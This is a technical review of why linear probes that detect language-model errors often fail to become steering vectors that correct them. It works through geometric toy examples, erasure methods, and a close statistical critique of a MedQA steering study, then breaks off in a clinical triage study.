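# Alternatives to linear probes and additive steering for interpreting and correcting model errors

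## What probes read and what steering vectors change

A language model is a neural network that continues text. It splits the text into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each token into a vector (a long list of numbers), passes these vectors through a stack of layers, and then assigns a probability to every possible next token. The vector that the model computes at one layer and one token position is an *activation*. Since the mid-2010s, researchers have trained small classifiers, called *probes*, on recorded activations to predict properties such as a word's part of speech. More recently, they have applied probes to the model's own mistakes, and probes can often predict from an activation that the coming answer will be wrong. The simplest way to change an activation to try to correct the answer is to add a fixed vector, but this often fails. On medical exam questions, for instance,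 researchers could decode a model's errors from its activations but could not correct them this way. Part of the reason is geometric, and activations with only two coordinates can illustrate it.

In a transformer, the architecture behind nearly all current language models, the layers communicate through a running sum called the *residual stream*. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes this sum as starting at each position with the token's embedding. Each layer then takes a linear projection of the sum so far, computes something from it, and adds the result back. What a layer adds stays there unless a later layer removes it, even if no later layer uses it. The individual coordinates aren't special, because rotating the whole space, along with every matrix that reads from or writes to it, would leave the model's behaviour unchanged.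 So researchers look for directions in the space rather than single coordinates.

A *linear probe* takes an activation h, computes a weighted sum of its coordinates, w·h + b, and predicts that a property is present when this score passes a threshold. A nonlinear probe computes a score that can't be written as a weighted sum, usually with a small neural network. The usual metric for both is AUROC, the probability that the probe scores a random positive case above a random negative one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A property is *decodable* by a stated kind of probe if that kind of probe predicts it better than chance.

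A probe's direction can be found by averaging the activations of each class and subtracting one average from the other. This *difference of means*, Δμ, doesn't account for how much examples vary within a class. The Fisher discriminant, w = Σ⁻¹Δμ, where Σ is the within-class covariance, corrects for this by giving less weight to directions in which examples of the same class vary a lot.

*Fixed additive steering* replaces an activation h with h + αv, where α is the strength and the *steering vector* v is the same for every input. *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (Turner et al., 2023) computes v from a single pair of prompts, such as one about love and one about hate, by subtracting one prompt's activation from the other's. *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (2023) averages these differences over hundreds of pairs to reduce noise, so v is a difference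 of means, and adds v at every position after the prompt.

### The linear representation hypothesis

People expected a direction that detects a concept to also change it because of the *linear representation hypothesis*, the claim that models encode concepts as directions or flat subspaces of activation space. Its appeal goes back to the word embeddings of 2013, in which the vector from "king" to "queen" was nearly the same as the one from "man" to "woman". Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, counted 2 new papers using the phrase in 2022 and 447 in 2025. They distinguish a strong form of the hypothesis, in which all features are directions, from a weak form, in which some are. Circular representations of the days of the week count against the strong form. The weak form is hard to refute because any feature that turns out not to be a direction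 can be treated as an exception.

In 2024, Park and colleagues gave the version that matters for steering. It says that the pairs that define a concept share a subspace, that a linear probe can measure the concept, and that adding a vector can modify it. They showed that a suitable inner product (a rule for lengths and angles) unites the three. If that held everywhere, the same direction would serve both to read a concept and to change it. Much practice has proceeded as if it did. For example, *Representation engineering* extracts one "reading direction" per layer and uses it either as a classifier or for control, as *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) describes.

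But the proof concerns only the last layer, just before the model's output matrix, whereas Lee and colleagues find that steering usually works best in the middle layers. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (Yao, Li and Liu, 2026) raises a more basic difficulty, which is that a probe and a steering vector are different kinds of object, even though a computer stores both as d numbers. If we change coordinates so that the first one doubles, a displacement of (1, 0) becomes (2, 0), but a probe with weights (1, 0) must become (½, 0) to keep its scores the same. The two arrays no longer match, so "the same direction" has no meaning for them until someone chooses a geometry. Lee and colleagues similarly distinguish the claim that a feature is linearly decodable, which is about how the representation forms, from the claim that later layers use it, which needs an intervention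 to test.

### An unused copy

Suppose an activation has two coordinates, h = (c, t), where c is either 1 or −1. The model answers "yes" when c is positive and "no" when it is negative. An earlier layer copies c into t, so the activation is always (1, 1) or (−1, −1), but no later layer uses t.

A probe with weights (0, 1) uses only t and predicts every answer, with an AUROC of 1. Adding any multiple of (0, 1) to the activation changes t, the copy, but leaves c and therefore the output unchanged. More test data from the undisturbed model would not reveal this problem, because c and t always match there.

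The difference of means works better here because it is (2, 2), so adding it also moves c. But noise can again make a good probe a poor steering direction. Suppose both coordinates carry the signal, +1 or −1, plus independent normal noise with variance 4 in c and ¼ in t. The difference of means is still (2, 2), but the Fisher discriminant is (½, 8), almost entirely along t. The Fisher discriminant is the better probe, with an AUROC of 0.998 against 0.915 for the difference of means. It is much worse for steering, since a push of length 1 along it moves c by only 0.06, against 0.71 along the difference of means.

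Real models show a milder form of this. In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, Sadeghi and Becker (2026) tested a continuous range of directions, from a regularised Fisher discriminant to the difference of means, as both probes and steering vectors in three models of 8 to 12 billion parameters. They compared steering effects with the side effect on unrelated text held equal, so that no direction could appear stronger just by disturbing the model more. Probing was best near the discriminant end, with an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.98, and fell to between 0.60 and 0.89 at the difference of means. Steering worked best with directions closer to the difference of means in 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept. For truthfulness, the best probe direction had 21 to 64% of the steering effect of the difference of means. For sentiment, it steered about as well as the difference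 of means, which Sadeghi and Becker attribute largely to using different texts for probing and steering.

Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, offer a way to measure how far a given direction resembles t. For a small push v, the change in the probability of a concept's words is approximately

σ(Jv) × σ(r) × Corr(r, Jv),

where J says how much each output score moves per unit of change in the activation, r marks the words that express the concept, and the model's current output probabilities weight the standard deviations σ and the correlation. The first factor, *capacity*, is the sensitivity of the output to v at all. For the copy t it is zero. The second is large only if the concept's words already have some probability without having nearly all of it, and the third can be negative, in which case the vector suppresses the concept it should promote. All three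 depend on the context, which is already a reason to doubt that one fixed vector will serve for every input.

In four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, Shafran and Geva found the output sensitive to only a few dozen directions at a time, about 1% of the residual stream's dimensions. Difference-of-means vectors had 26% more capacity than linear probes. When they restricted probe training to high-capacity directions, median steering improved by 17 to 118%, depending on the model, and detection fell by only 3%. This suggests that ordinary probes pick up a good deal of t-like material, and that restricting their training can often avoid this with little loss in detection.

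Some cases come close to the pure example. In *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026), a linear map recovered a truth bit from the activations with a score of 1.000. On the trials where the bit was 0, adding the fitted direction, with either sign, left the rate of truthful answers at zero. Such null results are hard to interpret because steering can fail for other reasons, such as the wrong strength or position. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026) checked for this by first steering at the answer slot itself. This changed none of 400 answers, so the paper drew no conclusion about whether the model used what the probe had found. Information can also be unused for one output but used for another. In *Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model* (2026), decodable concepts influenced the part of a physics model that estimates the uncertainty, but not the part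 that estimates a particle's direction.

### Classes with the same mean

In the second example, class A consists of the points (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and class B of (1, −1) and (−1, 1). Both classes have their mean at (0, 0), so the difference of means is zero and gives no steering vector. No straight line separates the classes, but the product of the two coordinates does, since it is 1 for both points in A and −1 for both points in B.

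More generally, Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023) proved in *LEACE* that no linear predictor can beat the best constant under any convex loss if and only if all classes have the same mean. This result does not cover accuracy, which is not a convex loss, so a linear predictor with a threshold can still classify three of the four points correctly. Any linear score has an AUROC of 0.5 on these four points, but equal means do not guarantee this in general, as *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) notes. For example, if one class scores −1, −1 and 2 and the other always scores 0, both means are 0 but the AUROC is 1/3, or 2/3 with the sign reversed.

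The same pattern appears in a small model trained on moves in the board game Othello, as Lee and colleagues recount. Linear probes for whether a disc was black or white reached only 62 to 75% accuracy, while probes for whether it belonged to the player about to move reached 99%. Colour is in effect the product of whose disc it is and whose turn it is, just as the class here is the product of two coordinates. The code for colour looked nonlinear because the model linearly encoded ownership instead. Another solution is to add coordinates. *High-Dimensional Random Projection for Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) passes activations through a random matrix and a nonlinear function, then takes the difference of means in the larger space, where a signal absent from the original means can appear.

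Suppose that A points lead to wrong answers and B points lead to right ones, so a correction has to turn A into B. The point (1, 1) becomes a B point only if we add (0, −2) or (−2, 0), and (−1, −1) only if we add (2, 0) or (0, 2). No vector does both, so fixed additive steering cannot correct both errors. Flipping the sign of the first coordinate can. The flip is linear, because it multiplies by a matrix, but it does not add the same vector to both points, since it moves one to the left and the other to the right.

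The flip also turns the B points into A points. If a *correction* is a wrong answer made right and *damage* is a right answer made wrong, the flip yields two corrections and two cases of damage, a *net gain* of zero. Another map, also linear, sends (x, y) to (x, −x). It turns both A points into B points and leaves the B points where they were, for a net gain of two.

People often conflate whether the probe is linear, whether the intervention is additive, and whether the intervention is nonlinear. In the example with equal means, detection requires a nonlinear probe, and adding a fixed vector fails, but a linear map makes the correction. In the example with the copy, a linear probe is perfect, and addition works or fails depending on whether the vector changes c. So neither the failure of a fixed vector nor the need for a nonlinear probe shows by itself that a correction must be nonlinear.

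Some corrections require a nonlinear intervention. Suppose a coordinate h takes the values −1, 0 and 1, the model errs only at −1, and the correction must change −1 to 1 while leaving 0 and 1 unchanged. A linear map with a constant has the form ah + b. Leaving 0 unchanged requires b = 0, and leaving 1 unchanged then requires a = 1, so the map leaves −1 unchanged too. Taking the absolute value of h makes the correction. A rule that adds a vector only when a probe flags an error is nonlinear in the same sense, even if the vector is fixed.

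The table sorts the main interventions by these criteria. The vector v has length 1 where it defines a projection. R rotates the activation by a fixed angle within a chosen plane, and P keeps only the part of an activation that lies in a chosen subspace.

| Intervention | New activation | Same shift for every input? | A matrix plus a constant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed addition | h + αv | Yes | Yes |
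| Projection | h − v(v·h) | No | Yes |
| Rotation | Rh | No | Yes |
| Affine map | Mh + b | Only if M is the identity | Yes |
| Replacement | h − Ph + Ph′, with h′ from another input | No | Yes, for a given h′ |
| Learned nonlinear map | h + g(h), with g a neural network | No | No |

*Angular Steering* (2025) presents rotation in a plane as a generalisation of both addition and projection. According to *Selective Steering* (2026), the method turns activations *to* a target angle. Unlike rotation by a fixed angle, this can't be done with a fixed matrix, because how far each activation turns depends on where it started. Replacement, which researchers also call an interchange intervention, is especially good at exposing an unused copy. Replacing c with its value from an input with the opposite answer switches the model's answer, but replacing t in the same way has no effect.

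### Two older checks on probes

An early concern about probes, which predates steering, was that a probe might learn the task itself instead of reading information already in the model's representations. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, tested for this with the language model ELMo. They gave every word in the vocabulary a random part-of-speech tag, the same at each occurrence, and trained probes to predict the tags. A probe can succeed at this *control task* only by memorising words. A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real tags and 71.2% on the random ones, while a probe with one hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%. The difference between a probe's two scores is its *selectivity*, which was 26.0 points for the linear probe and 4.5 for the nonlinear one. The nonlinear probe's high score on real tags was therefore much weaker evidence about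 what ELMo represents. Selectivity also changed the comparison between layers, because probes on ELMo's second layer were slightly less accurate than probes on the first but clearly more selective.

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) criticises this design because the control task gives each word a single tag, even a word like "love" that can be a noun or a verb. It argues that the task therefore hardly resembles language and that a pure memoriser does best at it. Researchers still compare probes with other kinds of controls. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used them to check whether its probes merely detected how far along a chain of reasoning a state came from. It shuffled the real labels among states at the same position and trained control probes on the shuffled labels. All 50 real probes in the main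 analysis beat their controls, by an average AUROC of 0.284 in one model and 0.263 in the other.

A control task would not catch the unused copy, though, because the probe on t has memorised nothing and the information really is there. Catching it requires intervening on the model. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) did this by removing the property from the activations. They trained a linear probe on activations of BERT, an earlier language model, and projected out the directions it used. They then trained a new probe on what remained, and repeated this until no probe did better than always guessing the most common class. The repetition is essential because, in the example with the copy, the first round might erase t and leave the output unchanged, and the output would suffer only after a second round erased c. The method therefore tests whether the model uses a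 property at all, not whether it uses the direction the first probe found.

Across the six properties Elazar and colleagues studied, the probe's accuracy had no significant relation to how much removing the property harmed BERT's word prediction. A linear probe could tell whether a word began a phrase with 85% accuracy, compared with 59% for always guessing the most common class, yet erasing this information changed BERT's word-prediction accuracy only from 94.0% to 94.2%. When the words BERT had to predict were hidden, as in its training, the same erasure lowered its accuracy by just under a percentage point. Removing coarse part of speech, however, cut accuracy from 94.1% to 61.9%, while removing as many random directions left it at 89.7%.

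Some of the harm came from the eraser, which took out 738 of BERT's 768 dimensions to remove grammatical dependency labels. Removing that many dimensions at random was nearly as destructive. In *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025) repeated the test for three properties, and for two of them random removal did more damage than targeted removal. They then tried two gentler erasers. Mean projection removes one direction per class, computed from the class means. LEACE rescales the space so that all directions have equal variance, projects out whatever correlates with the property, and undoes the rescaling, which changes the activations as little as possible. Removing dependency labels lowered word prediction from 94.1% to 79.5% with mean projection and to 86.8% with LEACE, while random removal lowered it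 by less than half a point. BERT did rely on the labels, but far less than the original 87-point drop suggested.

Researchers still use erasure on questions closer to error correction. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) projected a truth probe's direction out of one layer, which flipped a model's behaviour on 18.1% of statements. This shows that the direction has some causal influence, but the behaviour did not flip on most statements. Erasing a direction also does not identify what should replace it when the model is wrong.

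## Medical exam answers lost during long reasoning

*Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (Liu, 2026) studied medical exam questions that a language model usually answers correctly but sometimes gets wrong. These errors look like good candidates for steering because the model can evidently reach the right answer. The questions came from MedQA, a multiple-choice dataset with 10,178 training questions and 1,273 test questions. Liu mainly used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which has 32 layers and 4,096-dimensional activations, and repeated parts of the work on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

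Llama answered each training question ten times, reasoning step by step, at a sampling temperature of 0.8 (a higher temperature makes a model pick less likely tokens more often). Liu labelled a wrong answer *overthinking* if it was more than 200 tokens long and at least six of the ten answers to that question were right. More than 99% of wrong answers were that long, so in practice the label means a wrong answer to a question the model usually gets right. Liu uses the label to describe behaviour and does not claim that thinking for too long causes the errors. The evidence that it does is weak. Longer answers to these questions were somewhat less accurate (a correlation of −0.164), but dropping the instruction to reason step by step raised test accuracy by only 0.6 points, well within the noise, and the model may have reasoned at length anyway.

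Overthinking accounted for 10,713 of Llama's 34,532 wrong answers (31%), or 10.5% of all its answers. Correcting all of these without changing any other answers would therefore raise accuracy by about 10.5 percentage points at this temperature. Claude Haiku, a small Anthropic model, sorted most of the other wrong answers into those with false medical facts and those with correct facts but faulty logic. Human and AI annotators often disagreed about which of these two groups an answer belonged in, but Liu's main claims don't depend on this distinction.

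### What the probes detected

Liu recorded activations for 12,000 responses: 2,000 wrong ones of each type and 6,000 right ones to the same questions. The activations came from the last token of each response, after the model had given its answer. The probes were logistic regressions, a kind of linear probe, on the 50 directions in which the activations varied most.

According to the abstract, a probe separated overthinking from other wrong answers with 71.6% balanced accuracy, but the body of the paper gives 71.6% as plain accuracy. That is a much weaker result, because only a third of the wrong answers in the sample were overthinking, so always guessing "something else" would score 66.7%. Balanced accuracy, which averages the success rates on the two classes, was 62.3%, and the AUROC was 0.672. The probe recognised 90% of the other errors but only 34% of the overthinking ones. Liu reports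 p ≈ 10⁻¹⁶, but with thousands of examples, even a signal this weak can be highly statistically significant.

The same mix-up affects a comparison over time. A probe on the last token of the prompt, before the model had written anything, reached 54.4%. Liu compares this with 71.6% to argue that the signal arises during the response. But 54.4% is a balanced accuracy, so it should be compared with the later probe's balanced accuracy of 62.3%. Most of the signal still arises during the response, but about a third of the later probe's margin above chance was there at the start.

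All the long wrong answers to a question get the same label, so this probe in effect estimates whether the model usually gets that question right, which is less specific than detecting a reasoning failure. Another probe, which separated overthinking from right answers, is more relevant to correction and reached 81.5% at layer 17.

Even a probe for correctness may be a poor guide to when to intervene. In *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026) took wrong responses to hard mathematics problems and had the model continue many times from successive points in each. Some responses were recoverable at every point checked, while others had a fatal step, after which nearly every continuation failed. Starting again can fix either kind, so Liu's label presumably covers both. In a model of 8 billion parameters, a correctness probe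 rated 47% of the recoverable responses as probably right, and 81% of those with a fatal step. A correction to a response with a fatal step has to come before that step, but no single probe in the study located the step better than a rule based only on the response's length.

### Twenty-nine ways to add a vector

Liu tested steering on the MedQA test questions at a temperature of 0.1. The basic vector was the difference between the mean activations for right and wrong answers, scaled to length 1. In some settings, Liu used a separate vector for each of three failure types, matched to the input by cosine similarity. In others, Liu added one shared vector, the average over the three types, to every input. At a strength of α = 1.5, the added vector was about 17% as long as Llama's activations in the middle layers.

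The table groups the 29 settings by where their vectors came from.

| Source of the vector | Settings | Change in accuracy, in points | Significantly harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | 3 | −12.1 to +0.2 | 1 |
| Weights of a probe | 9 | −3.8 to +1.5 | 2 |
| Difference of means, added at 3 or 5 layers | 2 | −1.6 to +0.2 | 0 |
| Difference of means at the end of the prompt | 4 | +0.2 to +1.6 | 0 |
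| Projection onto a subspace of 1 to 5 dimensions | 11 | −6.2 to +1.8 | 4 |

Seven settings did significant harm and none significantly helped, although the abstract describes all 29 changes as approximately zero. Six of the seven used a general vector for correctness instead of one for a particular failure type. The shared vector caused the largest drop, 12.1 points, even though it pointed from wrong answers towards right ones.

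Liu meant the subspace settings to rule out the possibility that a single direction is too restrictive. Liu stacked several probe and mean-difference vectors, found the main directions among them, and projected the correction vector onto the space these directions span. But the projection was still a fixed vector, and Liu added the same one for every question. A larger subspace therefore changed the vector without making the intervention more flexible.

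Steering can change many answers while leaving accuracy almost the same. With the type-specific vectors at α = 1.5, it corrected 32.0% of the wrong answers and made 17.4% of the right ones wrong. Since Llama started with 65.1% right, that is about 142 corrections and 144 new errors. Most of the other settings also corrected around a third of the wrong answers, whichever vector they used. This is roughly what one would expect if many answers are unstable and almost any intervention makes the model sample a new one.

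Sadeghi and Becker found something similar with factual questions. They steered three models towards "unknown" on questions that each model had answered wrongly but got right in at least one of five further samples. This corrected 11%, 3% and 3% of the answers, while a random direction with the same side effect on other text corrected 6%, 6% and 9%. The sets were small, with 33 to 71 questions each, and the vector was meant to make the models abstain. Still, the result is a reason not to treat a correction as evidence that a vector carried information about the right answer.

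#### How much the null results rule out

Llama's accuracy without steering varied from 64.0% to 67.4% between runs, because the model samples its tokens even at a temperature of 0.1. Liu compared each steered run with its own baseline, which is better than using a common average but does not remove the noise. In *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, Wang (2025) distinguishes between noise from sampling different answers to the same question and noise from the choice of questions. When two models are compared on the same questions, the sampling noise is usually larger, so averaging several runs can make the comparison much more sensitive. Wang's rule of thumb is that the standard error of the difference in a single comparison, including both kinds of noise, is about √(p(1 − p)/N), where p is the accuracy and N is the number of questions. For Liu's test this is 1.3 percentage points, so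 a change has to reach about 2.6 points to be significant at the usual 5% level.

The type-specific vectors at α = 1.5 produced a change of −0.2 points, with a 90% interval from −2.4 to +2.0. This interval lies within the 2.5-point margin that Liu had set in advance as too small to matter, so the result is evidence against a meaningful effect. The results for other settings are less conclusive. One subspace vector gained 1.8 points, with a 95% interval from −0.8 to +4.4, which is consistent with both no gain and a useful one.

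Liu argues that the 29 results together are far more decisive than any one of them. Liu claims that if the true effect were at least 2.5 points, the probability of seeing all of them near zero would be below 10⁻¹⁵. The paper's own figures contradict this. Liu puts the power of a single test at about 20%, so 29 independent tests would all miss the effect with probability 0.8²⁹, or about 0.0015. The tests also aren't independent, since they share questions and use closely related vectors. Finally, the calculation assumes that every setting has the same true effect, but the practical question is whether any one of them works.

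Another concern is that the vectors came from responses sampled at a temperature of 0.8. When Liu sampled a few hundred training questions at 0.1, Llama answered most of the overthinking questions correctly, and false facts caused 68.8% of the remaining errors. The main test therefore included few of the errors that the overthinking vectors were built to correct. To check whether this mattered, Liu steered the model on 300 questions at 0.8, taking a majority vote over three responses to each. Steering corrected 29 answers and damaged 49, which lowered accuracy by 6.7 points, so there is no sign that matching the temperature would have made the method work.

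The broad pattern also held in other tests. On Qwen, nine settings changed accuracy by between −0.9 and +0.8 points. On 300 science and mathematics questions from MMLU, a general knowledge test, Llama's accuracy did not change with the type-specific vectors and fell by 7.0 points with the shared one. *Do Clinical Question Answering Systems Really Need Specialised Medical Fine Tuning?* (Ray, Kashyap and colleagues, 2026) provides weak evidence that added vectors can help. It reports gains of about 5 points, but on only 216 true-or-false medical questions, which most of the models it tested answered with a single token.

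Faulty code could also produce a null result, so Liu used the same code to steer refusals. A vector built from 20 harmless and 20 harmful prompts raised refusals on 50 borderline prompts from 4 to as many as 9. Seven of the 50 drew more refusals when Liu steered towards refusing than towards complying, and none drew fewer (one-sided p = 0.008). The code did change the model's behaviour in the intended direction, though this test used later layers and mostly higher strengths than the medical tests.

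Liu limits the claim to fixed linear interventions on the residual stream of two models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, and says it is not a claim of impossibility. Larger models might make fewer such errors, and several learned methods remain untested, including distributed alignment search, which learns which subspace to replace.

### Shared directions or necessary ones

Liu's explanation for the failure is that the overthinking signal is *entangled* with the computation that produces right answers. Part of the argument rests on a measure called the *specificity ratio*. Let v be the difference-of-means vector for one failure type and v̄ the average of these vectors over the three types. The ratio is the share of v's squared length that lies outside the direction of v̄:

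specificity = ‖v − proj(v)‖² / ‖v‖² = 1 − cos²(v, v̄),

where proj(v) is the part of v along v̄. For Llama the ratio was 0.119, so 88% of each vector's squared length lay along the shared direction. This follows almost entirely from how similar the three vectors are. If three vectors of length 1 all have cosine c with each other, the ratio is 2(1 − c)/3, and Llama's average cosine of 0.820 gives 0.12.

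The ratio can't show that the shared 88% is overlap with "task-critical computation", as the paper describes it. It compares one kind of error with other kinds, and doesn't measure what later layers compute. A vector from overthinking errors to right answers should resemble the vectors from other errors to right answers, since they all lead towards right answers. From this ratio alone, one could just as well have expected the shared direction to be good for correcting errors.

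The evidence for entanglement therefore has to come from interventions, and the most striking result is the 12.1-point loss. Liu offers two explanations and concludes that the data fit both. The error signal may happen to share directions with features that the model needs for its reasoning, so that changing one disturbs the other. Or the direction may itself be necessary for correct reasoning. In the first case, a better choice of direction might change the error signal without disturbing those features. In the second, there is no separate error signal to adjust, and a correction has to set the value that each question requires.

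Neither interpretation easily explains why the type-specific vectors did no net harm. A ratio of 0.119 means a cosine of about 0.94 with the shared direction, so adding either vector at the same strength should have nearly the same effect. Yet the type-specific vectors lowered the score by 0.2 points and the shared vector lowered it by 12.1. The step that matched vectors to inputs may account for the difference. When Liu reran some conditions to study the full responses, the overthinking vector did at least twice as much damage as correction. In these reruns, steering changed 38 to 56% of the answers and pushed them towards one letter, which then made up a third to a half of the answers. That looks more like a bias towards one option than a disruption of medical reasoning.

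Another difficulty is that Qwen's overthinking vector was about as unspecific as Llama's, with a ratio of 0.152, but adding the shared vector to Qwen's activations changed accuracy by only +0.5 and +0.8 points at the two strengths Liu tried. The same α may produce a smaller change relative to the size of Qwen's activations.

#### The erasure test

Liu also removed the overthinking direction instead of adding it. The intervention replaced each activation h at layer 16 with h − d(d·h), where d is the difference of means scaled to length 1. Accuracy fell by 3.6 points, as the intervention corrected 131 answers and damaged 177 (p = 0.010).

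Liu calls this LEACE in the abstract, but explains in a footnote that the full LEACE projection was not tested and that the name is left over from the code. The simpler projection does make the two class means equal, as LEACE requires, but it also removes something LEACE keeps. LEACE subtracts only part of each activation's deviation from the overall average μ, which leaves μ unchanged. Liu's projection also removes μ's component along d, which amounts to adding the same vector, −d(d·μ), to every activation. Unless that component is close to zero, the test combines erasure with fixed steering, and either could have caused the damage.

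A variant that first adjusted the direction for within-class variation lowered the score by only 2.1 points, which was not significant (p = 0.12). Liu takes this as a hint that the adjustment partly separated the error signal from the computation around it. But the adjusted direction had a cosine of 0.86 with d, and projecting it out leaves about half of the original difference between the class means, so the smaller loss may only reflect less complete erasure. A full LEACE projection would better distinguish these explanations, because it removes the whole difference while changing as little else as possible. If the score no longer dropped, that would favour the view that the error signal and the surrounding computation are separable.

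As a control, Liu erased ten random directions on a subset of 300 questions. Accuracy changed by +0.3 points on average, ranging from −2.0 to +3.3. Erasing the overthinking direction on the same subset changed it by −3.9 points. Liu reports p < 0.02, but this relies on a spread estimated from only ten values. Based on rank alone, if the overthinking direction were no different from the random ones, it would still have a one in eleven chance of producing the lowest accuracy.

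Random directions are also a weak control. *SteerCheck* (Luo, Liang and Xuan, 2026) tested them in a model with 14 billion parameters, where they were almost perpendicular to the steering vector under study, with cosines that typically differed from zero by about 0.014. Adding them had little effect on the behaviour being steered. Directions drawn from the eight along which the activations varied most had much larger effects. The top 5% of these had effects of at least 3.84, compared with 2.35 for the top 5% of purely random directions and 4.23 for the real vector. Something similar probably holds for erasure, since removing a direction along which activations hardly vary changes little. Liu's control shows that removing some directions does less harm than removing the overthinking one. To show that the harm has to do with overthinking, one would want to compare it with the harm from removing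 other prominent directions, such as the difference of means between two groups of responses that differ in topic or length.

### A learned nonlinear adapter

The one intervention that significantly improved accuracy was a small neural network. This *adapter* compresses an activation from 4,096 numbers to 64, applies a nonlinear function, expands the result back to 4,096 numbers and adds it to the original activation:

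h′ = h + f(h).

Liu trained the adapter on 3,200 activations to move overthinking activations towards the average activation of right answers. The loss was the distance between h′ and that average, plus 0.01 times a penalty on the size of f(h) for activations from right answers, to discourage the adapter from changing them. The adapter roughly halved the distance to the average, from 3.64 to 1.80.

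On the test questions, the adapter raised accuracy from 66.8% to 69.7%. It corrected 140 wrong answers and made 104 correct answers wrong, a net gain of 36 questions, or 2.8 points (p = 0.025). The 95% interval calculated from these counts is about 0.4 to 5.2 points. The adapter changed 25% of the answers, fewer than linear steering did in the reruns, and did not favour any answer letter.

Liu suggests that a nonlinear change can partly avoid the directions that a fixed vector disturbs, but the experiment doesn't isolate nonlinearity. Unlike the fixed vectors, the adapter also makes a different change to each activation and was trained on an explicit loss. Liu did not train a linear adapter with the same 64-number bottleneck but no nonlinear function between its two matrices. Such an adapter would share both of these properties and could also serve the training objective, for instance by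 replacing an activation's component in a 64-dimensional subspace with that of the average right answer. The strengths differed too. Liu calls the adapter's average push, which had length 3.07, comparable to linear steering at α = 1.5, but the linear vectors had length 1, so α = 3 is a closer match.

The adapter also differs less clearly from the linear methods than the labels "significant" and "not significant" suggest. Its gain of 2.8 points lies well inside the interval for the subspace vector that gained 1.8 points. In a smaller test, Liu used a correctness probe to decide at each token how strongly to add a linear vector. The best version gained 2.7 points, nearly as much as the adapter, but on 300 questions that is a net gain of 8 correct answers, which could easily be chance. Another problem with this test is that the probe was trained on finished responses but applied to unfinished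 ones, and under one rule it classified 93% of the tokens in them as heading for a wrong answer.

Variation between runs is another reason for caution. The unsteered baselines in the steering experiments differed by up to 3.4 points, or 43 questions, which is more than the adapter's net gain. A separate baseline with a different tokenisation setting reached 68.9%, only 0.8 points below the adapter. The significance test accounts for answers that flip at random in either direction, so this variation doesn't invalidate the result. But p = 0.025 from one steered run and one baseline run is modest evidence. Repeating both runs several times would be an easy way to strengthen it.

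Nonlinear probes brought almost no benefit. A small neural network classified the failure types slightly less accurately than a linear probe. A support vector machine with a nonlinear kernel, which draws curved boundaries between classes, raised the AUROC for correctness from 0.720 to 0.734. If nonlinearity helped the adapter, it probably didn't do so by revealing an error signal that linear probes had missed, but it could have helped by moving activations in ways that no linear map can.

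The adapter cannot be supplying the missing answer, because its training target was a single average over right answers to many questions and contains nothing about which option is correct for a particular patient. It may make the model's state more typical of successful responses, and the model usually contains enough knowledge to answer these questions from there.

### Abstaining and voting

The probes were somewhat useful even without steering. Liu trained one on layer 21 to predict whether a finished response was right, so that the system could withhold the answers it rated lowest. Its AUROC was 0.716 on held-out responses to training questions and 0.610 on the test questions, a drop that Liu attributes mainly to the change in temperature. The probe still outperformed five simple measures of uncertainty. The best of these, based on the spread of the model's output probabilities, reached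 0.569 (p = 0.009 for the difference). Withholding the 40% of answers with the lowest probe scores raised accuracy on the rest by 5.5 points, to 72.3%.

Asking the model to state its confidence worked at least as well, with an AUROC of 0.635. Liu leaves this method out of the main comparison because it requires a different prompt, which lowered accuracy from 68.9% to 63.2%. Unlike this method, the probe needs no extra text and doesn't interfere with the answer.

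A more direct way to correct overthinking is to sample several answers and take the most common one. This corrects every overthinking error in the ten samples that defined the label, because by definition at least six of the ten are right. On the test questions, which are more informative, a vote among ten answers reached 72.7% accuracy, 7.4 points above the baseline and well above the adapter, but it took ten times the computation of a single answer.

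The probe can also choose among samples by picking the response it rates most likely to be right. With three samples it reached 70.6%, against 69.2% for voting, though this difference could be chance (p = 0.17). With five, voting was slightly ahead, at 71.8% to 71.3%. With ten, the probe reached 70.7%, about the same as with three, while voting kept improving. This is probably because a larger set gives the probe more chances to overrate a wrong response, whereas voting averages out individual errors. At least one of the ten samples was right for 94.2% of the questions, but that figure overstates the model's ability, because ten varied guesses among a handful of options will often include the right one by luck.

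## Missed emergencies in clinical triage

Liu's probes were only moderately accurate, so steering might work better when the activations carry a clearer signal. In *Interpretability without actionability*, Basu and colleagues (2026) studied a task on which a probe seemed almost perfect. They gave two language models 400 short clinical cases and asked whether each contained a hazard that required action. Physicians had labelled 144 cases as hazards and 256 as benign. Half were vignettes that a physician wrote for the study, and half were anonymised messages about patients on Medicaid, the US public insurance programme for people with low incomes.

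The two models were Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which Liu also used, and Steerling-8B, which Guide Labs designed to be interpretable. The models replied in free text, and a keyword search counted a reply as detecting a hazard if it contained a phrase such as "call 911", "emergency room" or "call your doctor". By this measure, Qwen detected 65 of the 144 hazards (a *sensitivity* of 45.1%) and correctly raised no alarm on 216 of the 256 benign cases (a *specificity* of 84.4%). Steerling detected 51 hazards and raised 78 false alarms, which is barely better than chance.

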